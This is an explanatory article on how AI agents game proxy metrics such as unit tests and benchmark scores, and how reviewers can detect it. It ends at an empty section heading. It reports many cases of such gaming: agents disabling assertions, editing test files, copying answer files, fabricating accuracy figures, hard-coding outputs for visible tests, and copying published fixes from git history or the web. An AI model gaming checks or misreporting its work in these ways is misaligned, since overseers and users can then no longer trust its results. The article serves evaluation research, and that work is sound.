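# Proxy metrics for AI agents that can be gamed, and how review interfaces can flag them

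## What is a proxy metric, and when is it being gamed?

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a file editor. People give agents jobs such as fixing software, answering customers and booking travel, and they rarely have time to check each result in full. Instead, they rely on a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for the goal, such as tests passed, tickets closed, a high rating or the agent's own message that the job is done. The goal is whatever the person who set the task wants to be true at the end. Gaming a proxy metric means raising it in a way that does not serve the goal. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

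When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a software library, the agent reads the code, edits some files, runs the program a few times and stops. A grader then scores the work. The grader can be a person, a program or another language model (a model judge), but for code it is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that each run one piece of the software and compare the result with the expected one. If all the tests pass, the run counts as a success. The transcript records the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls, and what the tools returned. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

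When an agent is asked to fix a bug in a software library, the goal is to remove the fault and the metric is whether the tests pass. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a run that met the metric but not the goal. The bug caused an assertion, a line that halts the program when some condition does not hold, to fail when certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, disabled the assertion instead, and its submission passed the tests. This is a false pass, a run that the grader accepts although the agent did not meet the goal or met it only by a forbidden route.

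Graders can also fail good results. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

### Goodhart's law

The problem long predates AI agents. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper on UK monetary policy at a conference in Sydney, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Central banks had been choosing the measure of the money supply that had tracked inflation most steadily, but the relationship tended to break down once a bank used it to guide policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the original wording, in which a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known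 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about audits of British universities.

Strathern's sentence is a little too strong for agents. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a metric that helps improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation is useless or harmful. Tests, for example, catch many bad fixes, but they become less reliable when a person or a training process optimises for the test result itself.

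### Omission, leakage and tampering

"Reward hacking" is a loose term. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, lists several mechanisms under it, from exploiting visible test cases to manipulating the environment in which the code runs. Separating omission, leakage and tampering helps reviewers because each needs a different fix.

Omission means the metric leaves out part of the goal. The tests for a bug fix may cover the case in the bug report but not speed, readability or the other features that rely on the same code. The o4-mini run is an example of omission because the model changed only the library, not the grader, and the tests evidently did not check whether the program now handled overlapping keys correctly. More tests would help, especially held-out tests, which the agent cannot see while it works.

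Leakage means the agent can reach the answer, or material that reveals it, during the task. The o4-mini run came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs that open-source maintainers fixed long ago, so the fixes are on the web. CAISI caught another OpenAI model, o3, downloading a newer version of a library and reading how someone else had solved the problem. Extra tests don't catch this because the copied fix works.

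Tampering means that the agent changes the grader, its inputs or its reported result. For example, an agent tampers when it rewrites the tests so that its broken code passes. CAISI saw several models edit test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this never worked because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.

When the grader's answers leak to an agent, it can game the metric and still give a correct answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must search a 50-megabyte service log and write out the identifiers of certain records. Doing the search takes about eight tool calls. One o3 run finished in two by listing the contents of the task folder, finding the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copying them out. The benchmark scores correctness and integrity separately, so it recorded this run as both correct and an exploit.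 The identifiers are still usable, but the pass is almost no evidence that the agent can be trusted with next month's log, which will come without an answer file.

The answer file also shows why exposure and use need separate names. Exposure means that a task can be gamed, and use means that a particular run gamed it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) created exposure on purpose. They hid the solutions to text-based games in a file system and used software to record every run that opened the file. A flag is a mark in an interface that warns a reviewer that a metric or a run may not mean what it seems to. It can report either exposure or use. A flag for exposure casts doubt on every score from the task, including those of agents that never opened the file.

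### Why omission needs no intent

An agent can produce a false pass by omission without noticing that the metric has a gap. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, explain this with a model from economics. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people who do several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns. The person who set the task values all of these dimensions, but the grader rewards only some.

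Let w be the true value of a dimension, r the reward the grader attaches to it, and λ the grader's share of influence on the agent, between 0 and 1. The agent behaves as if a measured dimension had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one had only (1 − λ)w. It puts less effort into the unmeasured dimension than the person would have chosen, and possibly none.

For example, suppose a programmer cares equally about whether a bug fix passes the tests and whether it is easy to maintain. The agent has 100 units of effort, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50–50. Now set λ to one half and suppose the grader rewards only the tests, at their true value. The agent then gives the tests a weight of 1 and maintainability a weight of 0.5, so it splits its effort 80–20. Someone who measured only the tests would see quality rise by 26%, even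 though maintainability falls by 37% and the total that the programmer cares about falls by 5%.

The model doesn't describe what the agent knows or wants, and Wang and Huang say the agent only has to behave as if it followed such weights. They also claim that reward hacking is a structural feature of any finite evaluation, not a correctable bug. That claim rests partly on the assumption that effort on one dimension doesn't improve the others, but in software it often does. An agent that understands a fault well enough to pass a demanding test will also tend to write a cleaner fix, so good tests can improve qualities they don't measure.

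Agents sometimes exploit an omission knowingly. In another of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model, made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. In its written reasoning, it described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure. A scoreboard would show the same green mark for this run as for one where an honest agent overlooked something the tests did not cover, so a reviewer would need the transcript to tell them apart.

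### Two official definitions of cheating

Two government bodies that test AI models define cheating differently. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and how the task is built, solving the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide cheating into solution contamination, which is leakage, and grader gaming, where the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. *Background*, a companion page from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, adds that a model can cheat without breaking a rule, and that whether it cheated depends on the evaluator's intent rather than the model's own understanding of the task.

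*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action that a model takes to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit, and that is either out of scope for the task or explicitly against its rules. AISI counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. The two bodies agree that cheating does not prove deceptive intent.

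CAISI's and AISI's definitions differ on a run from CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit a named vulnerability in the software on a target server. The grader checks only for an effect, such as the server no longer responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o ignored the vulnerability and flooded the server with random data until it went down, and the grader recorded a pass. CAISI counts this as cheating because the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could exploit that particular flaw. However, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the instructions at the time never said the model had to use it. On a strict reading, AISI's definition does not cover the run, because the server was the agent's proper target and no rule forbade flooding it.

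One could answer that naming the vulnerability already set the scope, and AISI's phrase is loose enough to allow that reading. CAISI has since added a rule that the agent must use the described flaw, and with that rule the same flood of data counts as gaming under both definitions. So a change to the prompt can change whether a run counts as gaming under AISI's definition, but not under CAISI's, even when the agent does the same thing.

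The edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, changed no scores and left the measurement valid, because the scoring system restored the files. CAISI therefore lists these runs separately as unsuccessful cheating. AISI's method would count them with the rest, provided that the tests were off limits. Published cheating rates vary a good deal between models and tasks, and readers need to know which kind of count a rate uses. CAISI's figures for successful cheating show how many passes to remove from a score, while AISI's show how often an agent stepped outside its limits, whether or not it gained anything.

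### What retrying does to a score

A score can also become a worse measure of the goal without any change in the agent's behavior, if someone keeps the passing attempts and discards the failures.

As an illustration, suppose one attempt at a bug fixes it 40% of the time, passes without fixing it 10% of the time, and fails 50% of the time. Reported success is 50% and true success is 40%, a gap of 10 points. If the system instead retries until an attempt passes, and submits that attempt, four in five passes are still real, but nearly every bug ends in a pass. Reported success climbs towards 100% and true success towards 80%, so the gap widens towards 20 points.

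Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives exact formulas for reported and true success. Let s be the chance that the grader accepts an attempt, and a the chance that the attempt is both accepted and correct. With up to N independent attempts, reported success is 1 − (1 − s)^N. True success is that figure multiplied by a/s, so it can never exceed a/s, which here is 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

A weaker grader quickly increases the share of passes that are false. If honest successes stay at 40% of attempts and false passes rise to 30%, then 70% of attempts pass, and 43% of those passes are false.

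| Attempts allowed | Reported, 10% false passes | True | Gap | Reported, 30% false passes | True | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 15 | 91% | 52% | 39 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 70% | 17.5 | 97.3% | 55.6% | 41.7 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 77.5% | 19.4 | 99.8% | 57.0% | 42.8 |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 20 | 100% | 57.1% | 42.9 |

With one attempt, the agent under the weaker grader reports 70% and the other reports 50%, but the first fixes no more bugs than the second. With five attempts, both report nearly 100%, even though one agent's actual fix rate is about 20 percentage points lower.

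This arithmetic treats every bug as equally hard, which makes retrying look better than it is. Suppose instead that half the bugs are easy and half are hard. Each attempt at an easy bug has a 75% chance of a real fix and a 5% chance of a false pass. For a hard bug, the chances are 5% and 15%. The first-attempt averages are still 40% and 10%, but with unlimited retries, true success reaches 94% on the easy bugs and only 25% on the hard ones, or 59% overall. The gap between reported and true success is now 41 points, up from 20 in the simple calculation.

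Real tasks look more like the uneven mix. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from a competition mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, ten tries solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found a matching pattern in code, where problems that need more attempts tend to be harder and more prone to false passes.

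Stroebl and colleagues also studied when a model should stop retrying. They let models retry programming problems against a benchmark's original, rather limited tests, then used a much larger hidden set to check which passing solutions were correct. Each correct solution earned one point, and each false pass lost between zero and eight. When false passes were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing time was free. When the penalty was more than one point, the best number for a weak model could be zero. The models were from 2024, and stronger ones would do better on such simple problems, but more retries do not lower the share of false passes that a grader lets through.

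The same selection can happen even if the agent makes only one attempt. Some tests are flaky, meaning they pass or fail at random on unchanged code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a team that reruns its checks until they pass, without counting the reruns, will accept many changes that passed by luck. It recommends logging each rerun as a new check on the same version of the code, so that a reviewer can see how many tries a pass took.

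## How well does passing tests show that software works?

The retry calculation assumed a known share of false passes. For real software, someone has to measure that share by checking passing work against something other than the tests it passed. Researchers have asked maintainers to review the code, audited the tests, run extra tests that the agent never saw, and set tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

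### How a test suite becomes a score

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue, which reports a bug or a missing feature, with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into the main code or send back. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests used for grading. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is resolved. The second set, the regression tests, passes before and after the change and checks that existing features still work. The agent sees the issue and the code but not these tests. It passes a task only if every test in both sets passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it passes.

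SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers checked for fairness in 2024, but sound work can still fail. The project's own tests decide the grade, so a model that renames a method and updates the tests to match will fail, even if the new code is fine. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives this reason on its page *SWE-bench Verified* for prompting the model to leave the tests alone.

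Counting a task as complete only if every test passes can greatly lower scores. An agent that passes each of ten tests 90% of the time, independently, passes all ten only 35% of the time, so a dashboard could report either 90% or 35% for the same agent. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap on SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark that gives agents 101 assignments in a simulated software company. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

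Passing one test shows only that the code gave the expected output for one input. The code may still fail on other inputs, and its output doesn't show qualities such as readability. A larger test suite covers more inputs, but only the kinds its writers thought of.

Claude's C Compiler shows how a large test suite can miss a whole category of errors. Claude Opus 4.6, under continuous human supervision, wrote this 186,000-line program, which translates C code into machine instructions. It passes a standard compiler test suite of more than 900 C programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave it 299 tests, about half of them drawn from that suite, and it passed 83.3%. Almost all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite checks only that valid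 programs run correctly, so it could not have revealed these errors.

### What maintainers made of passing code

In March 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a comparison between SWE-bench Verified's grader and the software's maintainers. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents running on five models, the newest of which were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

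The maintainers reviewed each pull request on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing who had written it, and decided whether to accept it or request changes. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them the code had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them not to hold missing tests against a pull request, which favored the agents.

Maintainers have their own tastes, and a project's standards change. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%.

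After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap was about 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions. METR also expressed the difference as task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success is judged by the tests, and about 8 minutes when it is judged by the maintainers.

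Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests. Some changes had core failures, meaning they did not resolve the issue or had bugs of their own. Some broke other code in the project. Others worked but were of poor quality, such as being wordy or not following the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

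The 24-point gap overstates how often software that passes tests is broken, because a badly styled fix can still work. But style doesn't explain the whole gap. The results hardly changed when METR counted as a success any pull request that the maintainer judged at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge, a standard that about 85% of the human-written ones met.

METR lists several limits. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work after review, as a human developer normally would. METR therefore does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model dates from 2025, and current ones may do better. The study covers one benchmark and one agent setup, and maintainers may have recognized some of the old human fixes. The test score rose about 10 points a year faster than the acceptance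 rate, but METR treats this as weak evidence. When it included only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

METR also looked for the opposite error, good fixes that the tests reject. In a small check of 27 issues, it found one.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests after popular open-source projects had merged them, along with 5,044 human-written ones from the same projects and period. All of them had already passed whatever tests and reviews the projects used. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agent-written pull requests. If 10% of the human-written ones needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agent-written ones would. People and agents may take on different kinds of work, so the comparison is less controlled than METR's.

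### Strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them

A test suite can fail correct solutions as well as pass incorrect ones. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, calls correct solutions that fail "false negatives."

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified mostly found false negatives. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix. For example, one issue concerned a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignored type hints, which are programmers' notes about what kind of value they expect. The tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions,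 so a solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. For example, one pull request had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the agent received a description of only one.

Strict tests lower some models' scores more than others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. Such a test rewards a model for having seen the published fix in training.

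In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review of these, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each suspicious task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable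 tasks at 15–24%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests reject working solutions over details that the prompt never specified. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behavior. These three faults make good work fail, which lowers scores. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, which lets incomplete fixes pass and raises scores.

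The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1% (about 30). A plausible reason is that a reviewer can notice an overly strict test by seeing a sensible solution fail, but has to think of a missing check to find a low-coverage one. Both figures may be too low, because the first filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, where a task that every model passes because of a weak test would not stand out. The Verified audit was even less suited to finding weak tests, since it covered only tasks that a strong model often failed.

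Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose an agent correctly solves 70 of 100 tasks. The tests reject every solution on 10 tasks, accept any solution on 20, and are accurate on the other 70. If the agent solves 70% of the tasks in each group, it scores 0, 20 and 49, for a total of 69. That is only one below the correct total, but 6 of the passes are false and 7 correct solutions failed, so a reviewer can't use the accuracy of the total to judge a single task.

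The 80.3% score on SWE-Bench Pro is itself suspicious. Leaving out the low-coverage tasks, the engineers still counted about a quarter of the benchmark as having faults that should make correct work fail. If those faults blocked every solution, no model could score much above 75%, so some models must have met requirements that the prompt did not properly state. They may have guessed a name from the project's conventions or remembered the fix from training. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that some copied the fix from the project's version history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark over such copying.

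### Why visible tests invite fitted solutions

SWE-bench hides the grading tests from the agent. In everyday programming, the tests usually sit beside the code, and the agent can run them after each change, which helps it do honest work. In an experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 built software through a series of requests. Their pass rates rose by 4–5 points when they could see the tests from earlier requests. The models could use these tests to find changes that broke older features, but the tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on.

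A visible test also gives the agent an exact input and its expected answer. An agent that cannot write the general solution can add a special rule for that input, run the tests again, and do the same for the next failure. The resulting code may pass every visible test and fail on all other inputs. The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to check the training runs of its Qwen-Turbo model, and the reviewer flagged 30% of them for overfitting to visible tests. The flagged runs passed 52% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. Perhaps the model overfit mainly when it was already stuck, but the correlation can't show whether it did.

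### Comparing visible and held-out tests

One way to measure the problem is to let the agent work with one set of tests, then grade its program again with another. SpecBench, from Zhao and colleagues, does this for 30 large programming tasks. In each, an agent builds a program from a written specification. The reference versions range from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000.

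Each task has an average of 59 visible tests, which each check one feature, and 93 held-out tests, which combine those features the way a real user would. For a database, separate visible tests cover selecting records, joining two tables and grouping the results, and a held-out test does all three in one query. The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and the reference version passes both sets.

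Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap of a program c as

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test the share of held-out tests. Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of about 43–48 points under each of three ways of organizing its repeated attempts. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, even though their visible scores looked much the same.

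The gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. The number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features, and visible tests that check one feature at a time miss nearly all of those interactions. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

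The most blatant case came from OpenAI's Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that managed the attempts kept the candidate with the best visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

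Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues accept that these failures are not deliberate, but they still count any positive gap as reward hacking. That is too broad, because an unfinished program with no deliberate exploit can also have a large gap. The gap is better read as the amount by which the visible score overstates how much of the specification the program meets.

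The gap is also hard to interpret without its two component scores, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. This happened in some of the compiler runs. A small test suite also makes the gap noisy. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one moves the score by about 9 points.

Making the visible tests more thorough does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. Their explanation is that better tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal that it mattered, while an agent that finds the work too hard only gets more tests to fit its code to.

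The same method works for speed. In an earlier version of the project, agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score measured the speed of the program alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole AI model with it. In 74% of cases, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The gap between the success rates on the two scores widened from 26 percentage points after 10 rounds of changes to 58 after 100.

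### Tests that contradict the specification

Held-out tests show that a visible score is too high, but a reviewer must still work out whether the agent gamed the visible tests or just made mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of that doubt. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and changes the tests so that they conflict with the written instructions. If a function should return 4 for a certain input, a test may now require 5. In a second version, called "conflicting", one test requires 4 and another requires 5. The agents can see and edit the tests, but their instructions are to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any test that is wrong. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate measures how often agents game the tests.

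Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench tasks by running the altered tests on the original human fix and on the unchanged code. They dropped any task where either passed, which left 349 tasks in each version.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some agents edited the tests, while others found ways around them. One program counted how often the tests had called it and changed its answer on the second call. GPT-5 met two contradictory requirements by creating a value that compares as equal to any text. Making the test files read-only stopped the editing but not the other tricks. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on the altered tasks close to zero, but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

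These rates depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt, but only 1% with the strictest. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. An agent that passes the tests under that prompt has arguably just chosen between two incompatible instructions, so its pass is weaker evidence of gaming than a pass under the strictest prompt. Letting agents end the task by asking for human intervention also reduced GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

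Two papers from November 2026 have newer results. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) evaluated gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, before and after training it on coding tasks whose graders it could fool.

| Model | Impossible tasks | Passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one changed value | 76% | Zhong and colleagues |
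| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one changed value | 2.9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both versions | 21.7% | Ghosh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both versions | 2.8% | Ghosh |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both versions | 1.7% | Ghosh |
| gpt-oss-20b, as released | LiveCodeBench | 3% | Khursheed and colleagues |
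| gpt-oss-20b, after the training | LiveCodeBench | 38% | Khursheed and colleagues |

The papers used different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, so the table can't be used to rank the models or identify a trend over time. In Ghosh's experiment, the weakest and strongest models both gamed the tests far less than the middle one, so capability alone does not explain the rates. In every case of gaming that Ghosh observed, the model wrote special rules for the altered test. On 60 tasks with one changed value, Sonnet 5.5 passed 22 under the standard prompt, 8 when an added sentence said that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and 1 when the added sentence instead told it not to write special cases for the tests.

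Anthropic runs its own version of this test. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of a 2026 Anthropic safety report, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45%, or 37.5% with that instruction.

An ImpossibleBench rate measures how often an agent cheats when honest work cannot succeed. It does not measure the share of ordinary passes that are false, because the same agent may have no reason to cheat on a solvable task. Zhong and colleagues found that agents were more likely to game the impossible version of a task when the original was easy, so gaming is not confined to problems that would have been hard anyway.

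## How can a score rise because the agent reached the answers or the grader?

Benchmarks for AI agents often fail to keep the agent away from the answers and the grader. An agent usually works in a container, a sealed-off set of files and programs that behaves like a separate computer. Many benchmarks run the grader in the same container, which makes tampering possible, and some also leave the answers there, which makes leakage possible. Better tests don't prevent leakage, and they don't prevent tampering either, because an agent that can write its own results doesn't need to pass any tests.

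### Fixes left in the project's history

Most software projects use Git, which stores each change to the code as a commit. To set up a SWE-bench task, the benchmark's builders copy a project and switch it back to the last commit before the fix. This restores the old files, but the later commits stay in the copy unless someone removes them. An agent can search those commits with ordinary Git commands and read the maintainers' solution. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes this from training contamination because the model does not need to have memorized anything.

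IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of coding models, benefited from this kind of leak. Its developers first claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by listing the project's commits and copying the fix. The developers, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), later reported 76.2% in *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*.

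Poolside, another developer of coding models, caught the same problem during training. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that its Laguna M.1 model jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its results on other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected gaming. In the transcripts, the agent searched the commits for a function named in the task, found the commit that fixed the bug, and printed the whole change. Multi-SWE-bench had the same leak, and SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder form of it.

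### Solutions published online

Poolside removed the later commits, but its agent looked for the project on GitHub, which hosts most open-source code. When the team blocked GitHub, the agent tried web archives, another code-hosting site and public registries of software libraries. Some of these attempts failed.

Some of the searches were harder to judge. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent found and drew on a small published program that solved a similar problem. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss this as cheating, because recognizing that a problem resembles a solved one is a key engineering skill.

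CAISI found that agents had used published solutions on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. In each challenge, the agent must break into a system or examine files to find a secret string. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards, and some of these contain the string. CAISI confirmed that GPT-5 solved challenges this way in three cases and o3 in one. CAISI had also mistakenly left one secret string in a configuration file, where agents found it. Failed shortcuts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a secret string on at least one challenge, and none of the guesses worked.

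Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found far more copying in newer models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an auditing agent that read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which runs had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Across all runs, 57% found the fix on the web and 9% found it in the local history. In a task from another benchmark, a coding agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq, but the container held a version without the bug. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and searched for the fix.

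### Copied fixes and lost points

Cursor then reran the benchmark with the project's history removed and network access limited to approved library registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Opus 4.8 had copied fixes in runs worth about 55 of its 87 points, yet it lost only 14 points, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without copying. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, reports a similar result for an unnamed frontier model. That model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked.

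| Model and benchmark | Passes with a copied fix | Result without the leak | Share of copied passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified | About a quarter | Score fell from 81.4% to 76.2% | About 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | Score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% | About 26% |
| Unnamed frontier model, SWE-Bench Pro | 351 tasks | 237 tasks still solved | 32% |

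The first two rows assume that copied fixes explain the whole fall, which is only roughly true. Results also vary from run to run, and closing the network takes away documentation that an honest agent might use. Chance probably explains only a small part of the fall. Dan and colleagues cite another repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after leaks were blocked, while only 15 failures became passes.

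In all three cases, subtracting every copied pass would have lowered the score three or four times as much as closing the leak did. But the average doesn't show which tasks the model could have solved alone, so a reviewer still can't count a single copied fix as evidence of skill.

### When the harness supplies the answer

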